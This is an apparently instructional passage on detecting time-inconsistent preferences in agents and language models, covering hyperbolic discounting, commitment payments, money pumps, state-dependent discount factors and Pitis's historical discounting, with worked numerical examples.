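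A language model's choices can depend on how the question is worded. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that future-oriented prompts led some reasoning models to choose later rewards. If the prompts for the plan and the choice are worded differently, a reversal may come from the wording.

Random variation can also look like a reversal, but it should cause switches in both directions about equally often. If 15 of 100 answers switch to the sooner reward as it gets close and 13 switch to the later one, the observer has little evidence of anything but noise. If 25 switch to the sooner reward and only 3 to the later one, the shift is systematic.

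### Offering a paid commitment

The observer could instead offer to bind the agent to the 15 for a price. Five steps ahead, the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would pay up to 0.48, as before, and the naive one would pay nothing. An exponential agent that acts as it intends would also refuse, so the observer would learn little from a refusal.

An agent that gives up a little reward to bind itself isn't necessarily inconsistent either. Suppose an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 15 to a reward of 10 but picks at random 5% of the time, so it gets the 10 in 2.5% of cases. Five steps ahead, the 15 is worth 7.97 and the 10 is worth 5.90. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.025 × 2.07 ≈ 0.05 to prevent its random choices of the 10, although its preferences never change.

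Offering to lift the restriction once the agent can reach the smaller reward distinguishes a hyperbolic agent from an exponential one. At that point, the hyperbolic agent values the immediate reward of 10 at 10 and the later reward of 15 at only 7.5, so it would pay up to 2.5 to be released. The exponential agent still prefers the 15 and would pay nothing. Paying for a restriction and then for its removal, without learning anything in between, is much stronger evidence of inconsistency than either payment alone.

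### Offering a sequence of trades

Philosophers and economists often test preferences with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with, minus some money. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes the classic version. Someone who owns A prefers C to A, B to C, and a slightly worse version of A to B. If they trade A for C, C for B, and B for the worse version of A, they end up worse off than if they had kept A.

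This can't happen to an agent that prices every trade with one fixed value function, because such a function ranks all states in a single order. Suppose the agent pays up to the difference in value for each swap. Around a cycle of three states, the payments add up to

[V(B) − V(A)] + [V(C) − V(B)] + [V(A) − V(C)] = 0

The differences in estimated value around a cycle of any length sum to zero, even if the estimates are inaccurate. After the second trip through the earlier three-state chain, the agent's estimates were 1.8 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C. It would give up 9.2 to move from A to B, then accept 1 to move to C and 8.2 to move back to A. It would break even, despite a Bellman error of 8.1 at A.

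*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives the corresponding result for consumers. A set of purchases contains no money pump exactly when a single utility function minus the price paid explains all of them.

To make the agent lose for certain, a trader needs something to change between trades, such as the value function itself. In the earlier near tie, an update changed the value of going left from 10.00 to 9.97 and the value of going right from 9.98 to 9.99. Before the update, an agent holding a ticket for the right path would pay up to 0.02 to swap it for a left one. Afterwards, it would pay up to 0.02 to swap back. If later updates keep reversing the order, a trader who always offers both swaps for 0.01 each can profit without predicting the updates.

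The passage of time alone can reverse a hyperbolic agent's preferences. Five steps before the choice, an agent with a ticket for the reward of 10 would pay up to 0.48 to exchange it for a ticket for the reward of 15. On arrival, it would pay up to 2.5 to change back. It could lose almost 2.98 in total and end up with the ticket it had at the start.

The money-pump paper points out that such an argument is plausible only if the agent knows the sequence of offers in advance, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. A sophisticated agent that knew about both offers would refuse the first because it would foresee accepting the second. The naive agent could know about both and still lose, because it wrongly expects to refuse the second.

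An agent with a fixed value function can also lose if it receives less reward than it predicts. If it values C at 20 but collects only 10 there, it will still give up as much as 20 in reward to reach C. The loss shows that its estimate is wrong, but not that its preferences changed.

A trader can exploit Bellman errors in a similar way by letting a step pass between trades. Suppose the agent sells its place at A for 1.8, the place moves on to B as usual, and the agent buys it back for 11. The agent's loss, discounted to the time of the sale, is 0.9 × 11 − 1.8 = 8.1, which is the Bellman error at A. It has sold and bought back the same future rewards without learning anything about them. This works only if the agent sets its prices from the value function alone, because an agent that looked one step ahead would have refused to sell at 1.8.

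Some agents may not have a single value function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the estimates are 30 for one item and 20 for another, the person should accept 10 to exchange the first for the second. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, so no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

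*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a related failure. If a model's choices came from a single ranking with random noise, and it picked A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it would pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. All the models tested violated this rule significantly. A model can violate it without having circular preferences, so a violation doesn't guarantee that a money pump would work. Rawat recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, partly because the results vary with the prompt and the model version.

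### When the discount factor varies with the state

An observer who finds that an agent discounts more steeply in some places than in others might take this as a sign of inconsistency. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it needn't be. The paper starts from seven axioms for rational choice over time. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The others require indifference between policies that produce the same behaviour, dynamic consistency, and a distant future whose influence fades to nothing. Together they imply that the value of taking action a in state s is

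U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state)

where U also depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. This resembles the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor Γ can depend on the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as discounting wins out in the long run.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now or wait for a reward of 15. Waiting has a discount factor of 0.5, and the step before the choice has a factor of 0.9. At the choice, the agent compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. One step earlier, it compares 9 with 6.75 and plans to take the 10. The agent follows its plan because each step's discount factor stays the same wherever the agent evaluates it from. A hyperbolic agent applies a different factor to the same step as it gets closer.

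Pitis illustrates the extra freedom with a walker on a cliff who can move down but not up. The walker values staying forever on the high path at 50, on the middle path at 0 and on the low path at 100. Moving straight down to the low path is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and waiting one step first lowers these values to 60 and 70. No fixed γ below 1 fits all these numbers. With γ = 0.9, the values of moving down immediately and after one step imply that staying forever is worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path, which reverses their order. Discount factors of 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle one and 0.9 for every other move fit all the numbers.

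The walker's optimal behaviour doesn't reveal that its discount factor varies. Pitis proved that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. To detect the variation, an observer would have to know how the walker ranks suboptimal routes.

### Combining objectives with different discount rates

Varying discount factors do cause trouble when an agent adds up several objectives, each with its own γ. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and work gives 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

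| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again, and it ends up always playing, which is the plan it ranked last. An observer who sees only that the agent always plays could conclude that it doesn't value work.

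Pitis proved that no fixed way of combining such objectives avoids the problem in general. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that they rank two options equally whenever every objective does. When two options differ only according to the work objective, the combined agent must therefore discount that difference as the work objective does, and likewise for play. It can't do both with one discount factor unless the two objectives share it.

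The agent can follow its plan if the weights depend on history. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own γ, as the clocked Atari agent does with its heads. Suppose γ is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and that today play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Tomorrow, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. This makes the reward for playing depend on what happened earlier, but the agent only needs to store one extra number per objective.

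### Which moment prevails

An agent with two discount rates could make itself consistent by rewriting its own reward function. A naive agent would not do this, because it already expects to start working tomorrow. If the agent is sophisticated and each later self will play regardless of what happens today, it values its future at only 1.00, and it would give up as much as 2.20 to commit itself to playing once and then working.

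The obvious rewrite is to freeze the present weights and let each fade at its own rate. The agent's preferences at the moment of rewriting then override its later ones. An agent that rewrites itself today plays once more and then works forever, while one that waits ten days plays on each of those days and once more afterwards. Freezing also leaves the agent hardly caring about play, because after ten steps the weight of play relative to work has fallen to (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or 0.3% of the original.

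The agent could instead give both objectives the same discount factor. Its preferences would then be consistent, but play would be worth 0.5 and work 0.3 at every step, so it would play forever. The original agent ranked that outcome last at every moment.

A third approach is to choose the new reward by the long-run behaviour it would produce. An agent that regards play as an occasional indulgence could reward it only after nine days of work. This preserves some of both objectives, but the agent has to decide how much play it wants, which its original weights don't determine.

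Pitis argues against letting the preferences held at the first moment control all later decisions, because preferences change and later decision-makers shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. The paper proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights inherited from the past count for a fraction η and the present moment's weights for 1 − η. The first moment's weights apply throughout if η = 1, and only the present moment's weights count if η = 0.

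Pitis tested this on an agent that gradually comes to value play only as an occasional treat:

| η | Behaviour | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent's behaviour achieves 97% of the value, judged by its initial preferences, that it could have achieved if those preferences had full control. The agent is no longer fully consistent, because after 15 steps its later preference for occasional play takes effect and it departs from the plan that looked best at the start.
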